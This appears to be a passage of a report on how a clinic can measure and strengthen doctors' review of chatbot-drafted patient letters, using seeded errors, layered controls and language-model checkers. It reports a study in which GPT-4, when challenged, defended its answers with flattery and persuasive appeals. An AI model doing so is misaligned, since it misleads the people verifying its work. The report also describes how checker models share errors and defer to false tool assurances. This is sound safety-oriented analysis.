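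Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), studied how informative these scores are. They analysed nearly 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years, along with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which someone tried to get a real prohibited item through in their baggage. Screeners who caught more of the planted images also did better in the covert tests. But screeners caught a smaller share of the real items (79%) than of the planted ones. A clinic can therefore expect seeded errors to show whether its review is improving, but they may make the review look better than it is.

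The clinic could adapt the method as follows.

1. Choose errors from the hazard log, including omissions. The best ones are mistakes that the chatbot has actually made. Otherwise, alter a sound draft, for instance by deleting the warning about bleeding.
2. Ask a clinician who won't review these drafts to confirm that each error could harm the patient, that a careful doctor could find it, and that the rest of the letter reads normally.
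3. Put the seeded drafts into the queue at random, at an average of one per doctor per week.
4. Set the software to hold every seeded draft, whatever the doctor clicks. It then tells the doctor what the error was and brings up the original draft for an ordinary review.
5. Count a catch only if the doctor corrected the planted error or rejected the draft because of it. Tidying a sentence elsewhere in the letter doesn't count.
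6. Record the kind of error, the time, how many drafts the doctor had already read in that session, and whether the patient's record was open.

Suppose the doctors catch 14 of the first 20 seeded errors, or 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 85%. At a miss rate of 30%, about 47 of the 156 serious errors a year would reach patients, but across the confidence interval that number ranges from about 23 to 81. If the doctors caught 70 of 100 seeded errors, the range would narrow to between 34 and 62.

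The total also depends on the mix of errors. The doctors might have caught all 10 wrong doses but only 4 of 10 missing warnings. If two thirds of the chatbot's real serious errors were missing warnings, the catch rate that matters would be

1/3 × 100% + 2/3 × 40% = 60%.

Planting more errors would let the clinic measure its miss rate sooner, but it would also change that rate. The airport added a threat to 2.9% of its images. At that rate, the clinic would plant 29 errors a week, giving the doctors 32 serious errors to catch instead of 3. Because of the prevalence effect, they would probably catch a larger share than they normally do. Planting five a week would raise the total only from 3 to 8, but the clinic would need four weeks to plant 20. Airports welcome the prevalence effect and keep planting threats partly to keep screeners alert. The clinic could also keep planting errors, but if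 it stopped, it could no longer rely on the miss rate it had measured.

### The risks of planting errors

If the software fails to hold a seeded draft, the clinic will have sent a patient a dangerous letter that it wrote deliberately. The clinic should first test the hold with invented patients, and have someone account for every seeded draft at the end of each day. For errors that could kill, it can use copies of old messages with no patient's address attached, so the software has no address to send them to if the hold fails. The software must also keep the altered text out of the patient's record.

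The clinic should tell doctors that it plants errors, but not when. The airport's screeners also knew they were being tested. Secret tests might give slightly more natural results, but the doctors would have good reason to resent them, and the clinic needs the doctors to report real errors.

It would also be unfair to judge individual doctors on these results. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores, and the European Union requires extra training for those below a threshold. Buser and colleagues measured the scores' reliability, which is the share of the variation between people's scores that reflects real differences between them. It took roughly 100 planted images per screener to reach 0.7, which is good enough for a first indication. For decisions with consequences for a person, they recommend at least 0.8, which took an average of 214. They also confirmed a standard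 formula for other numbers of images. If 100 images give a reliability of 0.7, then 20 give

(0.2 × 0.7) ÷ (1 − 0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 0.32.

About two thirds of the differences between doctors' scores would then be due to chance. A doctor would need four years to reach 214 seeded errors at one a week. The clinic can use the pooled result to judge the review step, but it can't fairly rank the doctors.

Reviewers can also learn to spot the planted errors without getting better at finding real ones. Buser and colleagues cite an earlier study in which screeners thought about a third of planted images looked unrealistic. At the airport they studied, the catch rate rose over the four years, but they couldn't tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had got used to the images. The airport replaced at least a tenth of the images each year. Buser and colleagues advise replacing more, starting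 with the easiest to spot, when the average catch rate approaches 90%.

If the person who prepares the clinic's seeded errors always moves a decimal point, the doctors will learn to look for decimal points. New errors should come from recent complaints and from mistakes in recent drafts. The number should vary from week to week, so that a doctor who has caught one doesn't relax for the rest of the week. Screeners may make a similar mistake by concluding that a suspicious bag is safe when the software reports that it contains no planted threat.

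The clinic can check whether its seeded errors are as hard to catch as real ones. When it labels 1,000 saved drafts to measure the chatbot's error rate, it should find about 30 errors that matter, and it can look up whether the reviewing doctor corrected each one. If the doctors corrected only 10, they caught 33%, with an interval of 19% to 51%. If they caught 70% of the seeded errors, that would suggest the seeded errors are too easy. However, only about three of the 30 real errors will be serious, and the labelling takes two people about 170 hours in total. Any error that the doctor missed has also gone to a patient, so the clinic should label the drafts quickly and contact the patient when it finds a missed error.

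Neither method counts the errors that doctors add. To measure those, the clinic could include some drafts that are correct but look odd, such as one with an unusually high dose that a specialist has confirmed, and count how often doctors change them.

### Why a second reviewer adds less than expected

If one doctor misses two thirds of the errors, adding a second who misses as many would cut the share missed by both to 2/3 × 2/3 = 44%, provided their misses were independent. In practice the share is likely to be higher, because an error that one doctor misses is often hard for the other to see too.

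Swain and Guttmann's *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (1983) provides rules for this. Its method, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), has five levels of dependence, each with a formula for the chance that a person fails at a task when the previous task has failed. The formulas use *N*, the chance of failure if the tasks were independent, which is two thirds for the clinic's doctors.

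| Dependence | Second doctor's miss rate after the first has missed | Errors that both miss | Serious errors reaching patients each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* = 67% | 44% | 69 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*)/20 = 68% | 46% | 71 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*)/7 = 71% | 48% | 74 |
| High | (1 + *N*)/2 = 83% | 56% | 87 |
| Complete | 100% | 67% | 104 |

With high dependence, the second doctor stops 17 serious errors a year instead of 35.

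The exact percentages are poorly supported. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) points out that the handbook gave no documented basis for them and itself recommended revising them, yet analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park tried to estimate dependence from the errors of student operators on a nuclear simulator. For the eight pairs of actions they list, the estimates ranged from about 20% to 100%, compared with 50% in the handbook's "high" rule. Each estimate rests on only one or two cases where both actions failed. The pairs were also successive steps by one operator rather than checks by two people, so these results cannot provide better percentages for the clinic.

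A simple example shows that high dependence is plausible even if the two doctors never speak to each other. Suppose half of the errors are easy, and each doctor misses a third of them. The other half are so hard that neither doctor ever notices them. Each doctor then misses two thirds overall. But together they miss

1/2 × (1/3 × 1/3) + 1/2 × 1 = 56%,

exactly as the "high" rule predicts. A third doctor would help with the easy errors and do nothing about the hard ones.

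The second review can also make the first one worse. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* warns that people who expect someone to check their work may take less care. If the first doctor's miss rate rose from 67% to 80%, and the second still missed 83% of the remaining errors, 67% of all errors would get through, the same share as when the clinic paid only one doctor.

The clinic's second check works better if the second doctor can't see the first one's decision and starts from the patient's message and record. Human Reliability's *Checking is important for everyday life* (2024) separates independent double checking from the "primed" kind, in which the first checker passes on information that can bias the second. A doctor who sees a colleague's approval beside the draft has been primed, and a junior may hesitate to contradict a senior. Even when hospitals require independent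 checks, intensive care nurses reported that it was hard to find a free colleague and that they treated the checks as routine.

Healthcare has used double checks for years, but a 2012 systematic review cited by Watson and Sides found too little evidence to support or reject them when staff give medicines. The clinic should therefore limit the second review to the draft replies where it could matter most. If all the serious errors are in the 100 weekly drafts about medication, a second doctor who reads only those will stop as many serious errors as one who reads all 1,000. At two minutes per draft, the smaller review takes 3.3 hours a week instead of 33.

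### Giving the reviewer a source and a list

Improving the first review may catch more errors than adding a second one of the same kind. The transcriptionists who corrected nearly all the errors in dictated notes could compare the text with the recording, and the clinic's doctors have the patient's record. Watson and Sides recommend short checklists that specify which quantities to check and which source to use, and leave out low-risk items. The checker should also know what failure the check is meant to prevent.

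The clinic can draw its list from the hazard log:

- Does the message concern the person whose record is open?
- Does every drug and dose match the current record?
- Does a recent test result, allergy or pregnancy change the advice?
- What warning does this patient need, and is it in the reply?
- Does the reply promise anything that nobody has arranged?

A doctor can tick five boxes without checking anything. For the riskiest drugs, the software could prompt the doctor to type the dose from the record and then compare it with the draft. This takes a few seconds and is hard to do without looking at the record.

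These recommendations come mainly from experience in high-hazard industries, not from trials with chatbot drafts. But each item on the list corresponds to a type of seeded error, so the clinic can test whether it helps. If doctors keep missing promises of appointments after the clinic adds the question about them, the clinic can reword the question or find another control.

### Deciding before reading the draft

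Doctors could also write a one-line answer before the draft appears. For the patient on warfarin who asks about ibuprofen, the line might be "No; paracetamol; signs of bleeding". A draft that recommends naproxen or leaves out the signs of bleeding would then differ from the doctor's own answer.

The closest evidence is discouraging, because the volunteers in the simulated drone strikes judged each image first and still reversed most of the judgements that the robot contradicted. But they had no independent way to check who was right, while a doctor can open the record or look up the drug. The clinic should therefore have the doctor resolve any difference by checking a source, rather than just choosing between their own answer and the chatbot's. This takes little extra work if the doctor would have read the message and record anyway, so the clinic could try it on medication replies and compare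 the catch rates.

### Highlighting doubtful passages

Accenture, a consulting company, and researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested highlighting in a field experiment described in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*. Business researchers at Accenture had 70 hours to write two summaries of company profiles. They received text from ChatGPT and could use as much of it as they liked. For some participants, orange highlighting marked statements that might be false, and a blue list below the text showed what the chatbot had left out. Others also saw purple highlighting on text that matched the prompt or trusted sources. A control group saw no highlighting.

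| Highlighting | Omissions detected | Time compared with no highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | – |
| Possible errors and omissions | 54% | No significant difference |
| Possible errors, omissions and probably correct text | 48% | 43% longer on one task, 61% on the other |

People without highlighting missed 31% more errors than people with it in the first task and 10% more in the second. Marking text that was probably correct took a lot of time and had no apparent benefit, so the clinic should mark only what needs attention.

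The improvement in finding omissions is large, but people still missed nearly half of them even when they appeared in a list. The tool was also hypothetical. The researchers produced the highlighting with a mix of software and human work, so a product that has to find errors by itself may mark fewer.

Highlighting might also lead people to trust the text that isn't marked. The researchers deliberately left some errors unmarked, to measure when highlighting helped people detect errors. But the article doesn't give a separate detection rate for the unmarked errors, so it leaves this question open. The answer matters a great deal. Suppose the clinic's doctors would catch 90% of marked errors but, relying on the tool, only 10% of unmarked ones. If the tool marked 70% of errors, they would catch

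0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 10% = 66%,

twice as many as the third they catch without it. If it marked only 20%, they would catch 26% and be worse off. The clinic can find out which case applies by planting errors that the tool doesn't mark.

Participants barely noticed how highlighting affected them. All three groups gave almost the same answer when asked whether they had become more aware of the errors to look for. In *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps* (Stackpole), the MIT researcher Gosline attributes this to overconfidence and warns against "individual-level solutions for structural problems". Participants' final summaries were 60% to 80% identical to ChatGPT's text. Highlighting may lead people to correct a sentence, but it doesn't seem to make them rethink the whole answer.

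### Shorter sessions and fewer drafts

The European Union lets airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how their performance changes over that time, so the limit is partly a precaution. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, describes a study in which, when the workload was high, the share of planted threats that screeners caught fell by 2% after ten minutes and then fell faster.

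A fall of 2% is small compared with a miss rate of two thirds. The clinic should still divide the day's 40 drafts into four blocks of ten, because this adds almost no work. A limit on volume will probably help more, because breaks don't help a doctor who has only 45 seconds for each draft. If a proper check takes two minutes, a doctor can check at most 15 drafts in half an hour, and the other 25 have to wait or go to someone else. The clinic needs to decide in advance what happens to them, or the doctor will approve them in a hurry.

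### Warnings and feedback

A warning that the chatbot makes mistakes is the easiest measure to add and probably the weakest. In the Boston University experiment, a warning made people check summaries more but had no significant effect on how much they checked mathematics. A specific warning, such as "this chatbot has twice given the wrong dose of methotrexate this month", might work better than a general one, but the clinic would have to test that.

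Reviewers' attitudes to AI may matter more than their awareness. Scientific American describes a study in which people classified images with guidance that was right only half the time. When they believed the guidance came from AI, those who felt positively about AI did worse than those who felt less positively. This difference did not appear when they believed the guidance came from people. The doctor who campaigned for the chatbot may therefore not be the best person to review its riskiest drafts.

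Doctors also need to know which errors were caught and which were missed. According to Axios, a March 2026 study of service workers found that they neglected to check AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. A short weekly list of the errors doctors caught and missed, without names, would show them that someone is paying attention. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected more wrong answers when they received feedback and rewards, but they still accepted most of the wrong answers, so feedback can't replace the other measures.

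### Asking the chatbot whether it is right

Asking a chatbot "are you sure?" is a poor way for a doctor to check a dose they doubt. Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* describes a study in which 72 staff at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to choose which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts, many of them attempts to test the model's suggestions.

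When the consultants tried to validate an answer by questioning it, GPT-4 produced more statistics and arguments for it. If they persisted, the replies added apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but kept the original conclusion. Further challenges brought a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport.

Stephen Downes, who writes about education and technology, objects that the study used GPT-4, a model from 2023, and that its business case may not have had a correct answer. If it didn't, defending a recommendation was not necessarily a mistake. Readers also can't tell from the model's replies how often the consultants gave in. Newer chatbots may behave differently, and Axios describes the opposite problem, in which a chatbot immediately agrees that it was wrong and then makes another error.

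Both habits are reasons to check facts outside the chat. If the chatbot repeats that 5 mg is correct, or apologises and changes it to 0.5 mg, the doctor still doesn't know the right dose. Checking the patient's record can settle the question faster than the conversation does.

### What review costs

Reviewing 1,000 drafts a week at two minutes each takes 33 hours, or nearly seven hours for each of the five doctors. In a passage on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan says that an error-prone AI is still helpful if verifying its output is faster than doing the work.

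Suppose a doctor takes four minutes to write a reply without a draft. Writing all 1,000 would take 67 hours, so the chatbot appears to save 34. But doctors also have to rewrite the drafts they reject. If they reject a share *d* of drafts after a two-minute check, the average reply takes 2 + 4*d* minutes, and the chatbot saves time only if

2 + 4*d* < 4, so *d* < 50%.

If doctors reject a third of the drafts, the week's work takes 56 hours and the saving shrinks to 11.

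Doctors in real health systems have rejected far more than that. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4% of the drafts. Better prompts raised the figure from 12% to 20%. The software drafted a reply to every message, but 80% of messages never received a response, so many drafts only gave staff more to read. Replies still went out 6.76% faster, perhaps partly because people can reject a useless draft in a few seconds, which the formula leaves out. The clinic could avoid much of the waste by having a receptionist mark which messages need an answer before the chatbot drafts anything.

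The time saved has to be calculated using the time an effective check takes. At 45 seconds per draft, review takes only 12.5 hours and the apparent saving is 54 hours before any rewriting, but about 21 of those hours come from not checking the drafts against the record. As the clinic adds typed doses, second readers and time for seeded errors, the saving will shrink further, and for some messages it will disappear. If a patient takes five interacting drugs, a doctor may need six minutes to check the draft but only five to write the reply, so the chatbot shouldn't draft it.

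## Combining several controls

Safety engineers try to remove a hazard before guarding against it, so the clinic should first ask which messages the chatbot needs to draft. For those messages, it can add other controls to the doctor's review. The combined effect of the controls depends on which errors each one catches, as well as how many.

### The order of preference

CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*, a guide from the US public health agency, ranks five ways to protect workers. The best is elimination, which removes the hazard, for instance by changing a process to no longer use a toxic chemical. Substitution replaces the hazard with something safer, such as plant-based ink in place of solvent-based ink. Engineering controls, such as barriers and ventilation, keep the hazard away from people. Administrative controls change how people work, through training, job rotation or rest breaks. Personal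 protective equipment, such as gloves and respirators, comes last.

The first three rank higher because they need little human effort once they are in place. Ventilation, for example, protects even someone who is tired or new to the job, while a respirator has to be worn properly every time. According to HSE's *Safety report assessment guidance (technical aspects)*, operators of hazardous sites should show that they followed a hierarchy when choosing their measures. HSE adds elsewhere that they still need to do this even if they have a highly reliable automatic protection system.

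The ranking comes from work with chemicals and machines, so fitting it to text takes some judgement. The clinic might do it like this.

| Rank | Control at the clinic | What it stops | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination | The chatbot drafts no replies about medication or urgent symptoms | Every chatbot error in those replies | The sorting software overlooks a question about tablets in a message about a holiday |
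| Substitution | Fixed, approved replies answer common risky questions | Invented doses and forgotten warnings | The software picks the wrong reply, or the patient is an exception to it |
| Engineering | The chatbot works only from the patient's record and the clinic's leaflets | Many invented facts | The record is out of date, or the chatbot misstates it |
| Engineering | Software compares doses and allergies with the record and holds any draft that differs | Wrong doses, and drugs the patient is allergic to | The error is a missing warning, or bad advice that involves no drug |
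| Administrative | A doctor reviews each draft | Potentially any error | The doctor is hurried, or errors are too rare to keep attention up |
| Personal protection | The patient or a pharmacist compares the reply with the label on the box | Doses that differ from the prescription | The patient trusts the doctor's name, or buys the drug in a supermarket |
| After the error | The clinic corrects the advice and makes amends | Harm that is still avoidable or reversible | Nobody reports the error, or the harm is permanent |

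CDC notes that elimination and substitution, the top two ranks, may be the simplest and cheapest options at the design stage but can be difficult to add to an existing process. Before it signs a contract, the clinic can insist on software that lets it exclude topics. If it waited a year to exclude them, it would have to take drafts away from doctors who had arranged their day around them.

A substitute can bring its own risks. Stanley and Lettie suggest answering specific high-stakes questions with preapproved replies and leaving the rest to the language model. A fixed reply about a missed contraceptive pill can't contain an invented instruction, and the clinic can check its wording carefully once. But the reply could be wrong for patients who take an epilepsy drug that weakens the pill, and the software would send it to all of them.

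Restricting the chatbot to supplied sources helps only if the software finds the right ones. Stanley and Lettie point out that the chance of finding all the most relevant documents falls as the collection grows, and that the model may still misrepresent the documents it receives. Twenty current leaflets are therefore a safer source than the clinic's whole archive, where a leaflet from 2015 might match the question better than its replacement.

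An automatic check is fully an engineering control only if it acts by itself. Software that holds a draft until the dose matches the record still works when the doctor is tired. If the software only puts a yellow mark beside the dose, the doctor must notice the mark, work out what is wrong and correct it. *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) calls these steps "detect – think – do" and notes that companies claiming credit for an operator's check often consider only the first.

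Lawyers can use a similar check, with software that looks up every citation in a legal database and holds any brief that cites a case it can't find. A commentary on Mondaq recommends comparing drafts with such a database. This lookup directly addresses the accuracy of an AI's claim before it does damage, although the commentary says only human review does that. A lawyer still has to read the cases, because the lookup wouldn't catch a brief that cites a real case for something the judges never decided.

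The patient is often the last person who can stop an error, and the clinic can help them do it. Its software could add the recorded dose to each reply and ask the patient to phone if the label on the box shows a different one. Like a respirator, this check protects only people who use it properly. Confused patients who live alone are the least likely to compare the doses, even though they are in the most danger from a wrong one.

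Correction and redress limit the harm after an error has reached someone. The clinic needs a copy of every reply it sent, a way to find all the patients who received the same bad advice, and someone to phone them that day. A disclaimer does none of this. Stanley and Lettie describe a chatbot, launched by New York City in October 2023, whose answers conflicted with the city's own policies and could have led people to break the law. The city responded by adding a disclaimer and calling the launch a period of testing. In the Air Canada case, the tribunal pointed out that a customer can't be expected to know which parts of a website are more accurate than others, and a patient who reads that "AI can make mistakes" likewise doesn't know which sentence to doubt.

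### The Swiss cheese model

In the best-known model of layered controls, the psychologist James Reason compares each defence to a slice of Swiss cheese (*Human error*, 2000). A defence may be an alarm, a surgeon or a procedure, and the holes are its weaknesses, which keep opening, closing and moving. A hazard usually harms someone only when the holes in many slices line up for a moment. If a tenfold dose reaches a patient, this model is a reason to look at the out-of-date record and the overlong queue as well as the doctor who clicked "approve".

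*Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) reviews the history of the Swiss cheese model and its critics. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, regards it as a new version of the domino model of the 1930s, in which each event triggers the next. She objects that it assumes the barriers are independent and treats the alignment of the holes as partly random. Sidney Dekker argues that such a static picture encourages people to perfect each part and neglect the system as a whole. Other critics complain that it doesn't help users decide what the slices and holes are in their workplace. Reason conceded that no experiment could refute the model, but said that he had never intended it to be scientific in that sense.

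Larouzee and Le Coze reply that the critics address only the drawing from 2000 and ignore Reason's more detailed versions. They think its main value is as a picture that people with different expertise can share. But those people may interpret the picture differently. For *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, Perneger (2005) questioned 85 people, mostly in healthcare quality and policy, who said they knew the model well. When asked how to make care safer, 89% chose plugging a hole but only 32% chose adding a slice. Only about one in six recognised that a procedure that limits the consequences of an error is also a slice. The respondents were volunteers, so they probably knew more about the model than most. A team that uses the picture should therefore write down what each slice is, including steps that limit the consequences of an error, such as phoning the patient.

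For a clinic that wants to estimate its residual risk, Leveson's point about independence is the most important of these criticisms.

### How much two controls catch together

Suppose the doctors catch one third of serious errors, as in Biro and colleagues' experiment, and the automatic check of doses and allergies catches half. Of the three serious errors a week, the doctors alone would let through two and the check alone would let through 1.5. Together they could let through between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on how many errors both would catch.

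| Overlap between the doctors and the check | Serious errors that reach patients each week | Each year |
|---|---|---|
| The doctors catch only errors that the check also catches | 1.5 | 78 |
| The catches are independent | 1 | 52 |
| The doctors and the check catch different errors | 0.5 | 26 |

The middle row comes from multiplying the shares that each control misses:

3 × 2/3 × 1/2 = 1.

In the first row, the doctors catch no errors that the check misses. In the last row, the check stops 1.5 errors and the doctors stop one more. Each control's catch rate is the same in all three rows, but three times as many errors reach patients in the first row as in the last.

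The clinic is probably between the first two rows. Software that compares doses can't detect a missing warning, and doctors tend to spot false statements more easily than omissions. The clinic could try to move towards the last row by asking doctors to leave the doses to the software and look for missing warnings instead. That would make better use of their time, but nobody would check doses on a day when the software failed.

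The clinic could measure the overlap by putting the same 60 seeded errors through both controls, without showing the doctors the software's results. If the doctors caught 20 and the software caught 30, the clinic would still need to count the errors that both missed. There would be about 20 if the catches were independent, 30 if the software caught every error the doctors caught, and 10 if there was no overlap.

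### When a layer counts as independent

A common-cause failure occurs when one cause defeats several controls at once. Suppose a hospital halved a patient's dose last week and nobody has updated the clinic's drug list. The chatbot copies the old dose from the list into its draft. The software and a careful doctor then both check the draft against the same list, so neither catches the error.

Primatech's *The Importance of Diversity for Redundant Safeguards* explains that duplicating a safeguard reduces failures only to the extent that engineers avoid causes that would make both copies fail together. These shared causes can have little effect when controls are weak, but they dominate when controls are strong. Suppose the clinic improved both controls until each caught 90% of the three serious errors made each week. If their misses were independent, 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.03 errors a week would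 get through, or fewer than two a year. If both missed the same 10% because of out-of-date records, 0.3 a week would get through, or about 16 a year.

Layer of protection analysis therefore multiplies the failure probabilities only of independent layers. According to Primatech, a consultancy, an independent layer must still work whatever started the accident and whatever made another layer fail. Chambers does not count an operator as an independent layer if the operator relies on the same sensor as the control system. For the same reason, the doctor has to use the live record.

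In *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), who originated layer of protection analysis (LOPA), allow analysts to count any work group only once in a scenario, because a second operator from the same shift usually fails the test of independence. By that rule, two of the clinic's doctors count as one layer. A community pharmacist with separate dispensing records could be another, but only for replies that lead to a prescription.

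Bridges and colleagues also insist that a layer includes everything that could disable it. In the plants they describe, a pressure relief valve fails to open between 0.1% and 2% of the time. But about 1% to 4% of the time, the relief valve was useless because staff had left a nearby shut-off valve closed, even though the shut-off valve was tagged to stay open. The weakest point was often outside the device whose reliability the engineers had looked up. Similarly, the clinic's check fails if it skips a draft because it doesn't recognise a brand name, or stays off for a weekend after an update, even if it compares doses perfectly when it runs.

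HSE recommends different technology, physical separation, and independent maintenance and testing to prevent shared failures. For the clinic, a different source of information would probably help more than a different brand of software. Two products from different companies will both approve the wrong dose if they use the same out-of-date list. A pharmacy's record of what it dispensed yesterday might reveal the change.

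If two layers fail these tests, Bridges and colleagues tell analysts to replace the simple multiplication with an event tree or fault tree that shows the combinations of failures. The clinic can instead count the seeded errors that get past both controls, which is simpler.

### Excluding the riskiest messages

Suppose two of the three serious errors each week are in replies about medication or urgent symptoms. If the clinic stops the chatbot from drafting those replies, one serious error a week remains before any checks. Review and the automatic check together would also leave one a week if each caught errors independently of the other, but the restriction doesn't depend on anyone's attention.

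Exclusion depends on accurate sorting. If the software misses one in ten of the risky messages, and these are as error-prone as the rest, a tenth of the two errors, or 0.2, comes back. The remaining error may also be harder to catch. Once medication questions are excluded, the check of doses and allergies has little left to find, so the clinic can't assume that it will still catch half.

Doctors still have to answer the excluded messages themselves. Suppose, as in the earlier comparison, that they make two serious errors in every 1,000 replies they write, and that two thirds of those errors are also in replies about medication or urgent symptoms. Then about 1.3 serious errors a week would reach patients in replies that doctors wrote, and 0.7 in chatbot drafts that had passed review. The total is two a week, the same as if the chatbot drafted every reply and the doctors' review was the only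 check.

Exclusion therefore helps only if doctors write these replies more safely than that, or if something checks their letters too. Safer replies are plausible if the clinic gives doctors enough time for the difficult messages. Checking is easy to arrange, because software that compares doses with the record works equally well on doctors' letters.

### A second language model as checker

A dose check can't detect a missing warning in a letter, but another language model might. It could read the patient's message, the record and the draft, and list any problems for the doctor. This costs little and covers many more kinds of error than fixed rules. Research from 2025 and 2026 has found three weaknesses in such checkers.

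Models often make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave 1,000 questions about whether one statement follows from another to nine models from seven families. If their errors had been independent, all nine would have been wrong on fewer than one question. They were all wrong on 51. When they agreed unanimously, they were right 90.9% of the time. A standard formula converts the average correlation between the models' errors, *r*, into a number of independent votes:

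effective votes = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

With the same correlation, even a hundred models would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent votes. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included questions on which people disagreed, so some of the answers counted as errors are debatable.

Using more accurate models doesn't make their errors independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two answers in 400 cases. Each was right at least 91% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Together, the three were worth an estimated 1.4 independent votes, a measure of how much independent evidence a group provides, not of how often it is right. By the same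 formula, ten judges made by asking five weaker open models in two different ways were worth about 3.5 votes in the main test, although their majority vote was much less accurate.

Choosing a checking model from another company may help, but the evidence is mixed. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of models and instructions to check product labels, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more shared errors among models from one developer. Hossain and colleagues, however, found almost no such difference between leading models from the same provider and those from different providers.

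*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested the arrangement more directly, using 30 pieces of code and text written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. In one run, a fresh session of the same model found 56 of the errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both models found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85 (56.7%). Two reviews by Claude together found 64 (42.7%). Using a second company's model therefore helped more than repeating the review with Claude, but the two models' catches overlapped more than they would have by chance. If the catches had been independent, the models would have had only about 24 in common and found 96 together.

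The gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one, because the mixed pair did not significantly outperform two reviews by GPT-5.4. The figures also come from one of the more favourable pairings of runs, and software rather than people judged whether each finding matched a planted error. The mixed pair missed 65 of the 150 planted errors. Newer models will probably find more, but the clinic would need to test them on its own drafts with planted errors, especially missing warnings.

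The second weakness is that models defer to reports from other tools. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked language models to look for security flaws in computer code and gave them notes, some of them false, from a code-analysis program. When a note wrongly stated that the code contained a necessary safeguard, models detected up to 19 percentage points fewer of the real flaws than they did with true notes. When a note wrongly stated that a safeguard was missing, accuracy never fell significantly, because the models tended to look for the safeguard and find it.

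One model disputed 80% of the false alarms in its answers but only 28% of the false assurances, mostly because it failed to check them. When asked to verify each claim separately, the same model refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. Making this verification a separate step and then showing the model which claims had failed raised its accuracy on flawed code with false assurances from 54% to 66%. A second model gained only six points, which could be chance. Rewording the instructions at first appeared to work even better, but most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers repeated the test on new code.

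The clinic therefore shouldn't tell its checking model that "the dose check found no problems" or that a doctor has approved the draft. Either message could influence the model's check, leaving the clinic with one independent control instead of two. If the model needs the dose check's result, it should compare the dose with the record in a separate step before receiving it.

Checkers can also reject good work. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five models judge restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements. The models caught about 99% of the wrong recommendations but also rejected 39% of the correct ones. That share rose to 60% when each recommendation came with a detailed account of how the assistant had checked it, and the worst model's share rose from 58% to 96%. Two Claude models did better but still rejected between 22% and 37% of the correct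 recommendations.

The catch rate was high partly because the task was easy, as the model was always given the review that revealed the error. The false alarms were partly avoidable. The reviews in these tests didn't show which restaurant they described. Adding that label reduced the worst model's rejections from 96% to 65%, and one model that wasn't given the detailed account wrongly rejected only 5%. The clinic therefore has reason to label each item of evidence with the patient, drug and date, and to give the checker the draft without the chatbot's explanation of how carefully it worked.

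Even so, a false-alarm rate that seems tolerable in an experiment can make a checker useless in a clinic where serious errors are rare. At 39%, the checker would reject about 390 sound drafts a week while looking for three dangerous ones. Chen and colleagues calculate that the detailed accounts would be worth their extra false alarms only if missing an error were about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. This assumes that half of the items are wrong. With three dangerous drafts in 1,000, missing one would have to be about 5,000 times as harmful.

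### When a new control weakens an old one

Doctors may read less carefully once they know that software has checked the draft, just as they may when a colleague will check it. Suppose a cheap check catches a fifth of serious errors, and the doctors' catch rate falls from a third to a sixth because they rely on it. The number that reach patients is

3 × 4/5 × 5/6 = 2,

which is exactly what it was before the clinic bought the check. The stronger check, which catches half, would still be worth having if the doctors stopped catching anything, because 1.5 errors a week would get through instead of two.

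A green tick marked "safe" encourages this response. The software could instead list what it checked, for example "doses and allergies compared; warnings not checked". The doctor would then know what still needs checking, although people may stop reading any message that appears on every draft.

Running the software after the doctor's decision would preserve more of the doctor's independence. If the doctor approves a wrong dose, the software holds the letter and returns it to the doctor. The clinic can then count the wrong doses that doctors approved, which gives it a partial miss rate from real errors as well as seeded ones. Doctors will soon learn that the software checks their decisions, so this order reduces complacency but doesn't eliminate it. Doctors also have to reopen letters they thought were finished.

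If the software runs first, it removes some errors before the doctor sees them, but errors are easier to miss when they are rarer. The clinic should therefore measure the doctors' miss rate again after adding any control that comes before their review, including the exclusion of risky messages.

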